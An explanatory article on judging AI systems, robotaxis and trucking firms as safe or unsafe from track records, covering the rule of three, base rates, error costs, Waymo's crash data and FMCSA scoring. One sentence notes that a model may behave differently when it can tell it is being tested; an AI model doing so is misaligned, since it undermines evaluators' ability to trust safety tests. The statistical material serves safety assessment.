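# Classifying AI systems and developers as safe or unsafe from their track records

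## What it means to sort by track record

Sorting by track record means classifying an AI system or its developer, for example as "safe" or "unsafe" or with a letter grade, based on what people have observed so far. The track record may consist of incidents, uneventful use or test results. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something its operator had not allowed. Buyers, regulators, insurers and publishers of rankings all sort this way, and they often have to do so while the record is still short.

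Suppose a hospital group wants an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to handle its letters to patients. The vendor reports that the agent has completed 1,000 tasks without an incident, and the group expects to run 10 million. The group and the regulator who must approve the agent both have to judge from those 1,000 tasks whether they can call it safe.

Insurers already have this problem because AI lacks a loss history. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, the reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for AI model errors with limits of up to $50 million, while specialist insurers estimate the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities at tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. Insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are. Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring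 Will Define AI Insurance*, a law-firm commentary, proposes continuous monitoring as a substitute for the missing loss history.

### What people classify, and on what evidence

A classification can apply to a model version, a deployed product or a company. A model version is one trained model, fixed at a point in time. A product combines a model with instructions, filters, tools and permissions, and its vendor can replace the model without renaming the product. A company may train or sell many model versions and products.

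A record at one of these levels does not carry over to another without some argument. According to the commentary on Mondaq, model updates, new data, shifting user behaviour and changes in the surrounding software can alter results after launch, so an assessment may no longer hold a week later. The hospital group should therefore ask which version completed the 1,000 tasks, and with which permissions. A company's good reputation is even weaker evidence, since a careful company can release a poor product.

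The kind of evidence also varies. Harm that has occurred is closest to what a buyer cares about, but this evidence arrives late and depends on someone noticing and reporting the harm. Incident counts also have to be compared with exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Ten incidents in a thousand tasks is a much worse record than ten in a billion. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using the rates of such reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs.

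Test results come from a known number of trials and are available before launch. Their weakness is that a model may behave differently in use, especially if it can tell when it is being tested. Safety practices, such as having a human approve an agent's actions, are often easier to document than harm, but they are less direct evidence of it. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that underwriters now ask for records of bias testing, protocols for human oversight, model cards (a developer's published description of a model) and evaluation results. These all document tests or practices rather than losses.

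### Thresholds, rankings and grades

A pass/fail threshold judges each system against a fixed limit, such as one incident per 10,000 tasks, so all of the systems may pass, or none. A ranking only orders systems relative to each other, so the top system may still be dangerous. Grades sort systems into a few ordered groups and treat all systems in a group as tied.

A test can be long enough to check a model against a threshold but far too short to rank it against another model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of the security vendor APIsec, Kaur (2026) calculates how many prompts each takes when evaluators send a model harmful requests and count the harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has a less than 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without giving one. Showing that another model has half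 that rate takes about 3,679 prompts per model, if the test is to detect the difference 80% of the time.

Grades avoid comparisons that the data cannot support. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) develops a method for grading 97 large American employers. It uses data from an experiment in which researchers sent roughly 84,000 fictitious job applications, some under distinctively Black names and some under distinctively white ones, and recorded which applicants the employers contacted. The aim was to order the firms by the size of the racial gap in contact rates.

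Their method treats each pair of firms as a bet. A correct ordering scores λ, which is between 0 and 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a tie scores 0. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of being right exceeds 1/(1 + λ). When λ is 1, any probability above one half is enough, and every firm gets its own rank. Kline and colleagues treated a wrong ordering as four times as bad as a correct one is good, which makes λ 0.25 and the required probability 80%.

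This rule, adjusted for each firm's industry, sorted the 97 firms into four grades. The expected share of pairs in the wrong order was 5.2%, and the grades explained 47% of the variation in the gap between firms. But the grades lost a good deal of detail, since their expected correlation with the true order was only 0.32. Few records of AI systems come from an experiment as large or as controlled as this one, so a ranking that gives each of a dozen AI developers a separate place deserves suspicion.

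### How much risk a clean record leaves open

Suppose that every task carries the same probability p of an incident, and that the tasks are independent, meaning that an incident in one makes an incident in another neither more nor less likely. The probability of seeing no incident in n tasks is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open at the usual 95% standard, set this probability to 5%:

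(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has had no incidents in n independent trials, the statistical rule of three puts an approximate upper limit of 3/n on its incident rate. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing at least one incident would be more than 95%. Any rate between zero and 3/n remains compatible with the clean record.

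For the hospital group, n is 1,000 and the upper limit is 0.3%. The expected number of incidents is the volume of use multiplied by the rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also uses this calculation as a first approximation. At 0.3%, 10 million tasks would produce 30,000 incidents, but the vendor's record is consistent with any number from zero to 30,000. To bring the limit down to 100 incidents in 10 million tasks, the vendor would need about 300,000 clean tasks. The same division gives the number of miles that a driverless car would have to cover without a crash.

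Medical researchers have long known the rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

The assumptions behind the rule usually make the system look safer than its record justifies. Tasks tend to come in families, and a model that handles one routine letter well will probably handle the next one well too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. In Kaur's example, families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4. The hospital's 1,000 tasks would then be equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 0.3% to roughly 1%. The correction is approximate, as Kaur points out,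 but positive correlation within families does raise the limit.

A clean record is also informative only if someone was looking for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who meet a claim of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers observed, and for how long. A vendor who learns of errors only when patients complain has a cleaner record than one who checks every letter. The record also depends on what counts as an incident. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares two openly available models and reports that 6.10% of GPT-OSS's answers were gibberish and 14.14% of Gemma's were labeled "non-refusal". Each model's failure rate depends on which of these labels count as failures.

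Clean records still have some value. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1% would answer 520 independent prompts without harm only 0.5% of the time, so a clean run is strong evidence against a rate that high. The chance of a clean run rises to 59% at a harm rate of one in 1,000, and to 95% at one in 10,000. A short clean record can therefore rule out common failures, but it provides almost no evidence about rare ones, which may be the ones that matter for a widely used system.

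Better measurement can close some of the gap. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimated the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They fitted a line through the ten riskiest queries in the test and extended it to larger volumes of use. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were sensitive to the particular queries in the test, and the method assumes that test queries resemble those in use, but when a test produces no bad answers, it still provides far more information about risk than the count of zero does.

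### Why the upper limit is not the number to decide on

The rule of three leaves out what the assessor knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much this can matter with an example from radiology. A contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate.

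Now suppose the assessor had expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and had been 95% sure its rate was below 0.75%. Combining that belief with the 167 patients gives a mean estimate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues recommend being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means stating a starting belief openly and using the full range of estimates that follows from it, without substituting a worst case. This advice is sound when the assessor has a defensible starting belief, as with the contrast agent, where it came from long use of a predecessor. A buyer of a new kind of AI agent may have no comparable evidence, and a vendor's optimism is a poor substitute for it.

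### Base rates and the two kinds of error

Before anyone looks at a system's record, the starting estimate of the probability that it is unsafe is the base rate, the share of all systems that are unsafe. Sorting by track record can then produce a false alarm, which labels something safe as unsafe, or a miss, which labels something unsafe as safe.

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 10 are unsafe. During the observation period, each unsafe system has a 50% chance of a visible incident, and each safe system has a 10% chance. A regulator flags every system that has had a visible incident.

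| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Safe | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

Of the 14 flagged systems, 5 (36%) are unsafe. Of the 86 others, 5 (5.8%) are unsafe. The flag is informative, since a flagged system is about six times as likely to be unsafe as an unflagged one, but most flagged systems are safe and half of the unsafe ones were not flagged. If only one system in 100 were unsafe and the flag's error rates stayed the same, under 5% of flagged systems would be unsafe. If half of all systems were unsafe, 83% of flagged systems would be. The same incident record can therefore justify very different conclusions depending on the base rate, and nobody has measured that rate well for AI systems.

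The effect is extreme for very rare conditions. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes how Smith's newborn daughter became the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after some 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one child in 250,000. Smith and colleagues calculate that a positive result would make the diagnosis certain if the test never gave false positives. If it gave one false positive in 13,000, the probability that a child who tests positive has the disorder would drop to 4.9%. The 13,000 correct results were not enough to show which false positive rate was closer to the truth.

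### When a label should change a decision

Whether 36% is high enough to act on depends on what the two errors cost. Let q be the probability that a system is unsafe. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of q times the cost of a miss. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

q > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

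Doctors use the same rule, and can also infer from a patient's risk threshold how the patient weighs the two possible errors. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

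The next table applies the rule to the 100 systems. The last three columns give each policy's total loss, where one false alarm counts as 1.

| Cost of a miss | Restrict if q exceeds | Restrict none | Restrict the 14 flagged | Restrict all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 14 | 90 |
| 2 | 33% | 20 | 19 | 90 |
| 5 | 17% | 50 | 34 | 90 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 200 | 109 | 90 |

If a miss does twice as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator should restrict only the flagged systems, though this reduces total harm by only one unit in 20 compared with doing nothing. If a miss does 20 times as much harm, even the unflagged systems, at 5.8%, are above the threshold for restriction, so the regulator should restrict all 100. In this example, the label affects the decision only when a miss does between 1.8 and 16.2 times as much harm as a false alarm.

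The harm from each kind of error also determines how long a clean record has to be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards an unsafe deployment as 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially thinks a model is equally likely to have a given harm rate or half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, the regulator needs 915 clean prompts before approving the model, and if it is one in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097. The hospital group would lose less by starting with a small number of letters that staff check before sending than by waiting for such a record. This reduces the harm from a miss while the record grows.

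### Confidence in a yes-or-no claim

A label such as "safe" leaves out how sure the assessor is. Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, have the same gap. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, observe that these generally end in a binary claim, for example that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They compare this claim to a forecast of sunshine. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can predict sun and add that confidence in the prediction is 95%. The confidence has to be stated separately because it describes how reliable the forecasts are.

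High confidence is hard to reach this way. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, which had seven components that all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, each component needed 99.3%. This assumes that the components are independent and that no part of the argument backs up another, so a case with several separate lines of support might need less confidence in each. A developer may also have more confidence in a weaker claim, such as that the probability of damage above a stated sum stays below a stated percentage. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for the most advanced AI systems, so each developer has to judge how much is enough.

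## Waymo's driving record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its crashes and the miles its cars drive, so its crash rate can be calculated. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo's Safety Impact dashboard, they had 55 fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%.

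The figure combines crash reports that a federal order requires, mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily, and an estimate of how often human drivers crash on the same streets.

### Where the numbers come from

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. The order at first covered any property damage, however slight, so a raw count of reports is a poor measure of safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reviewed the reports for 2021 to 2024 and had 736 crashes left after removing duplicates and irrelevant cases. Human drivers would probably have reported only 22% of these to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

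In June 2025, NHTSA raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable to $1,000, with exceptions. According to the dashboard's release notes (Waymo, 2025), companies must still report crashes with less damage if their car struck something or no other vehicle was involved. No data on human drivers match these criteria, so Waymo stopped comparing minor crashes with a benchmark. Companies must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment. To decide whether an injury was serious, Waymo requests the police report and checks whether it lists anyone in the crash, inside or outside Waymo's car, as killed or incapacitated.

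NHTSA does not ask for mileage. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, but other companies do not, so according to IIHS it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash. Without mileage, an increase in crashes that comes from adding cars can look like a decline in safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while its crashes per million miles fell.

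The human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and state estimates of distance driven. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that the dashboard covers, which exclude freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the benchmark for crashes with any injury, assuming that 32% go unreported. They make no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or in which an airbag deploys.

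The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles are both in the denominator. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with the lower number would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

### Three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58

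The dashboard's figures for serious crashes are enough to recover the counts behind them. Let E be the number that the benchmark predicts and O the number that occurred. The dashboard gives the difference as 55 and the reduction, before rounding, as 94.82%:

E − O = 55 and O/E = 1 − 0.9482

Solving these gives an E of about 58 and an O of about 3.

Chance could easily have made the count two or six instead of three. Statisticians usually model counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently at a constant average rate. Under this model, a count of 3 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 8.77 for the true average. Dividing both ends by 58 gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 1% to 15%, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The human data cover billions of miles, so they add almost no random error. They could still be biased, but either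 the human benchmark or Waymo's mileage would have to be more than six times too high for the top of this interval to match human drivers.

The evidence for a single city can be much weaker. The dashboard shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because Waymo had none in either city. In Los Angeles, with 67.1 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well under the human benchmark of 0.15. Atlanta has only 8.6 million miles, so its upper limit is 0.35, which is above the benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers would average about two serious crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

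The pooled result took years to become this clear. When Waymo had 22 million driverless miles, NBC Bay Area reported experts' warnings that conclusions might be premature. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* reports that, at around that point, the company had classified one crash as causing a serious injury. Today's benchmark rate would predict about five over that distance, but with so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could still have equaled the benchmark. The reduction has been steady since. Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* gives 92%, Waymo (2026) gives 94% at 220 million miles, and the latest figure is 95%. All three imply a total of about three serious crashes, so the percentage rose because Waymo drove more miles.

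The latest count may rise, since Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it has the police report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a June 2026 federal report that a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and that the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. A fourth crash would lower the reduction to 93% and widen the interval to 82–98%.

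### Which crashes Waymo avoids

Crashes with any injury are common enough to compare by type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, did this over 56.7 million miles, dividing crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which summarises the results, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injuries in single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly.

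The dashboard applies the same method to nearly five times the distance. The next table gives its counts of crashes with any injury. The 95% intervals come from the Poisson calculation above and treat the benchmark as exact.

| Crash type | Benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
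| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to 99.7% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37% to 73% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The reduction in crashes is smallest when another driver rear-ends a Waymo car, which careful driving can do little to prevent. Smart Cities Dive reports that in the IIHS study Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. The dashboard counts crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviews 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and attributes most of them to human error. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault was due to a mechanical failure in Austin,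 where a front wheel came off a car.

The IIHS study is the best outside check, although it still depends on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. It counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

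In the IIHS results, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. Its rate in Austin was 4% higher, but according to Collision Repair Mag Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. Waymo notes that California's police data systematically miss crashes with only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. But Los Angeles is also in California, so this can explain only part of the San Francisco result.

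### Deaths

Even human drivers would have had few fatal crashes over this distance. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people less often than human drivers do. The answer was about 275 million miles. This is the rule of three solved for distance, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

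n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of that distance at the end of June 2026, after driving about 100 million miles in the previous six months. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and at least two crashes involving driverless Waymo cars have been fatal. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, lists the first in San Francisco in January 2025. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), an empty Waymo car was yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove away.

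With two fatal crashes, the same standard requires about 580 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would meet it around the end of 2027 if it had no more fatal crashes. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Comparing Waymo's two with that figure gives a 95% interval of 8% to 244% of the human rate, so Waymo's cars could be far less deadly than human drivers or more than twice as deadly.

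This comparison is rough. The national rate includes freeways and rural roads. It also counts each death once even if several vehicles were in the crash, so a benchmark that counted every vehicle involved would be higher and favour Waymo.

Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths and does not report them separately. It points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence that the software does not repeat common human errors, but much weaker evidence about errors that only software would make.

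### Objections to the comparison

Critics object that Waymo chooses where it drives. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo answers that its benchmark comes from the same areas and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. But the weighting does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and it cannot correct for how little snow these cities get.

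The benchmark also strongly affects each city's result. Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95, so the reductions are 90% and 71%. The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

A stricter benchmark might leave out drunk or distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo says that a comparison with all drivers shows how its service changes current road safety, and that nobody has good figures for the miles sober drivers cover. Insurance data allow a partial test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re led with Waymo, covering claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury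 claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

Waymo's cars may also have fewer injury crashes because they often drive with nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026) uses state data to show, in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes with an injury and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle both fell by 82%, so empty cars probably account for little of the reduction in injury crashes.

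Crash rates still depend on the company's mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids them by comparing the mix of crash types in federal reports with the mix among human drivers. This method cannot measure a crash rate, but it too shows that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars.

Software updates are a harder problem because the dashboard pools miles from every version since driverless service began. It pools them because smaller samples would give less certain results. Waymo replies that it tests each release before deployment and that recent miles dominate the total. The first half of 2026 accounts for 37% of the miles. A serious fault in the newest release could still take months to affect the pooled rate.

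### The class that the record supports

The data support classifying driverless Waymo cars on surface streets in five metropolitan areas, through June 2026, as safer than the average human-driven passenger vehicle in the same areas. Per mile, the Waymo cars had fewer crashes with any injury, fewer with a serious injury and fewer with an airbag deployment. The serious-injury result holds for the five areas together, but not yet for Atlanta alone. This classification does not cover deaths, freeways or other companies' cars.

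Waymo's crash data does not establish that its cars are safe enough, because a car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous fault that its developer ought to fix. Waymo makes the claim that its cars are safe enough in a separate safety case before it releases a new version, and uses the crash data afterwards to check its process.

### What regulators have acted on

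Regulators have mostly acted on specific faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software because some had passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the update everywhere. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

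Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's reason as "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Three Waymo cars had entered one zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo had known about the problem for months. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, it stopped freeway driving in May, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed in July. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* cites a later recall filing that lists eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November.

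Waymo stressed that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway service in other states as well. Its reply is accurate, but the crash record could not show whether the cars drove safely through construction zones, because a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone only adds crash-free miles. The dashboard's benchmark also excludes freeways. The DMV did not have to wait for a car to hit a road worker before acting, and it let Waymo continue service on surface streets, where the evidence is strong.

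Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had to stop all driverless service in California in October 2023, when the DMV suspended its permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The DMV alleged that Cruise had withheld video of the incident.

One serious crash reveals little about a company's crash rate. By San Francisco's current benchmark, human drivers have one about every 2.6 million miles. Cruise's minor crashes provided better evidence because they were more frequent. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise crashed significantly more often than the human benchmark over about 750,000 driverless miles in the city, while Waymo crashed less often than the benchmark over about a million. But the suspension also concerned what Cruise had told the DMV. The DMV learns about crashes largely from the companies, so once it doubted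 Cruise's account of this crash, it had less reason to trust the rest of Cruise's record.

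## How the United States sorts trucking companies

Waymo's cars drive enough miles for the company's own record to provide an estimate of their crash rate, but most trucking companies are far too small for that. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, reports that the country had more than 531,000 active motor carriers, the companies that run commercial trucks and buses. About two-thirds of the carriers in the audit had fewer than four vehicles.

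The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucking companies but cannot investigate them all. Since 2010 it has used a scoring method called the Safety Measurement System to decide which companies to contact or investigate first.

### From violations to a score

The system scores carriers in seven categories: unsafe driving, crashes, limits on driving hours, vehicle maintenance, drugs and alcohol, hazardous materials, and driver fitness. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) describes the calculation, which uses roadside inspections and crash reports from the past 24 months.

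FMCSA weights each event by severity and age. A violation gets a severity weight from 1 to 10, depending on how closely FMCSA associates it with crashes. A crash gets 1 if a vehicle had to be towed and 2 if someone was hurt or killed, plus 1 if hazardous material escaped. FMCSA then triples the weight of events from the past six months, doubles the weight of those between six and twelve months old, and leaves the weight of older ones unchanged. It excludes crashes that the carrier has shown it could not have prevented, whereas Waymo's dashboard counts crashes regardless of fault.

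The weighted total is then divided by exposure. For most categories, exposure is the number of inspections, also weighted by age. For unsafe driving and crashes, it is the number of vehicles, adjusted upwards for some carriers whose vehicles cover many miles.

Suppose inspectors have checked a small carrier's drivers four times: twice in the past six months, once nine months ago and once 18 months ago. The inspections have a total weight of 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9. One of the recent inspections and both older ones found a logbook violation with a severity of 5, so their weighted severities add up to 15 + 10 + 5 = 30. The carrier's measure for driving hours is 30/9, or 3.3. If the other recent inspection had found the same violation, the measure would have been 5.0.

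FMCSA ranks this carrier against others with three to ten inspections and gives it a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst. Carriers with more inspections are ranked in separate groups, such as 11 to 20 or 21 to 100. The carrier keeps its percentile only if at least three of its inspections found a violation in the category, and exactly three did.

The last step is to compare the carrier's percentile with a threshold. For driving hours, unsafe driving and crashes, the threshold is 65 for most freight carriers, 60 for carriers of hazardous materials and 50 for bus companies, whose crashes can do more harm. A carrier at or above the threshold may get a warning letter or an investigation. Some serious violations found during an investigation also flag a carrier for 12 months, whatever its percentile.

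### What happened to the carriers it flagged

GAO tested the method by recalculating the scores of 314,757 carriers from their records between December 2007 and December 2009, then counting their crashes over the next 18 months. Only 28% of the carriers had a score in any category. The other 72% had none, mostly because there was too little information about them. These carriers were not necessarily safe, and they accounted for 14% of the later crashes.

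FMCSA classified carriers with bad scores in several categories as "high risk". Of these 7,201 carriers, 61% had no crash in the following 18 months. As a group, though, they had 8.4 crashes per 100 vehicles, about two and a half times the average of 3.4 for all carriers in the audit.

GAO then tried a stricter rule, scoring only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category, and dropping the separate groups.

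| | FMCSA's method | GAO's stricter minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers with any score | 89,212 | 44,008 |
| "High risk" carriers | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Share of these that later crashed | 39% | 67% |
| Their later crashes | 12,624 | 22,961 |
| Their crashes per 100 vehicles | 8.38 | 8.25 |

The rise from 39% to 67% probably has more to do with fleet size than with accuracy. The two high-risk groups had almost the same crash rate per vehicle, but the crash counts and rates imply that their average fleet grew from about 21 vehicles to 46. A larger fleet is more likely to have at least one crash even if its drivers are no worse. A carrier with one truck and a true rate of 8.4 crashes per 100 vehicles would have a 92% chance of no crash in the 18 months, so the lack of a crash would not by itself make flagging that carrier a false alarm.

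The stricter rule would still help FMCSA use its investigators well. High-risk carriers under this rule averaged 3.8 later crashes each, compared with 1.8 under the existing method, so each investigation could prevent more crashes. The rule would be much less useful to a shipper comparing the safety of two carriers.

GAO's criticism of how the system treats small carriers is more convincing. In the unsafe-driving category, nearly all one-vehicle carriers with a score were above the threshold. A carrier needs three inspections with violations to get a score, and FMCSA ranks it against others with a similar number of these inspections, however many vehicles they have. Three violations divided by one truck gives a much higher rate than three divided by 30. A single extra violation, even a minor one, can therefore move a one-truck carrier from having too little data for a score to being a priority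 for intervention.

FMCSA replied that a small carrier with several violations has shown repeated risky behaviour despite having few vehicles on the road. This is a fair reason to look at the carrier, but its violation rate is still imprecise. A minimum based on exposure, like GAO's, avoids the problem because it includes carriers with many inspections and no violations in the ranking, whereas a minimum based on violations excludes them.

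### Why FMCSA counts violations at all

The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a review of the system, says that the most direct approach, predicting each carrier's crashes, is not feasible, partly because carriers have so few crashes in any given period. Violations are more common and so provide more data, but they help only if they are related to crashes.

For individual carriers, that relationship is hard to establish. GAO examined 754 of the regulations in the system and found that 593 were each violated by fewer than 1% of carriers. Only two regulations had a substantial and reliable association with crashes in all of GAO's tests. In the driver fitness category and the drugs and alcohol category, carriers above FMCSA's threshold had lower crash rates than the scored carriers below it.

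FMCSA points to its own 2014 test, in which carriers flagged in at least one category had a 79% higher future crash rate than active carriers flagged in none. This result is compatible with GAO's because a score can identify a group that crashes more often than average while providing little information about any one carrier in it.

The National Academies report that FMCSA uses crashes per mile to assess crash risk, but more than half of the carriers in GAO's data had not reported their mileage. Some states also cite certain violations more often than others during inspections, so a carrier's score can depend on where it drives.

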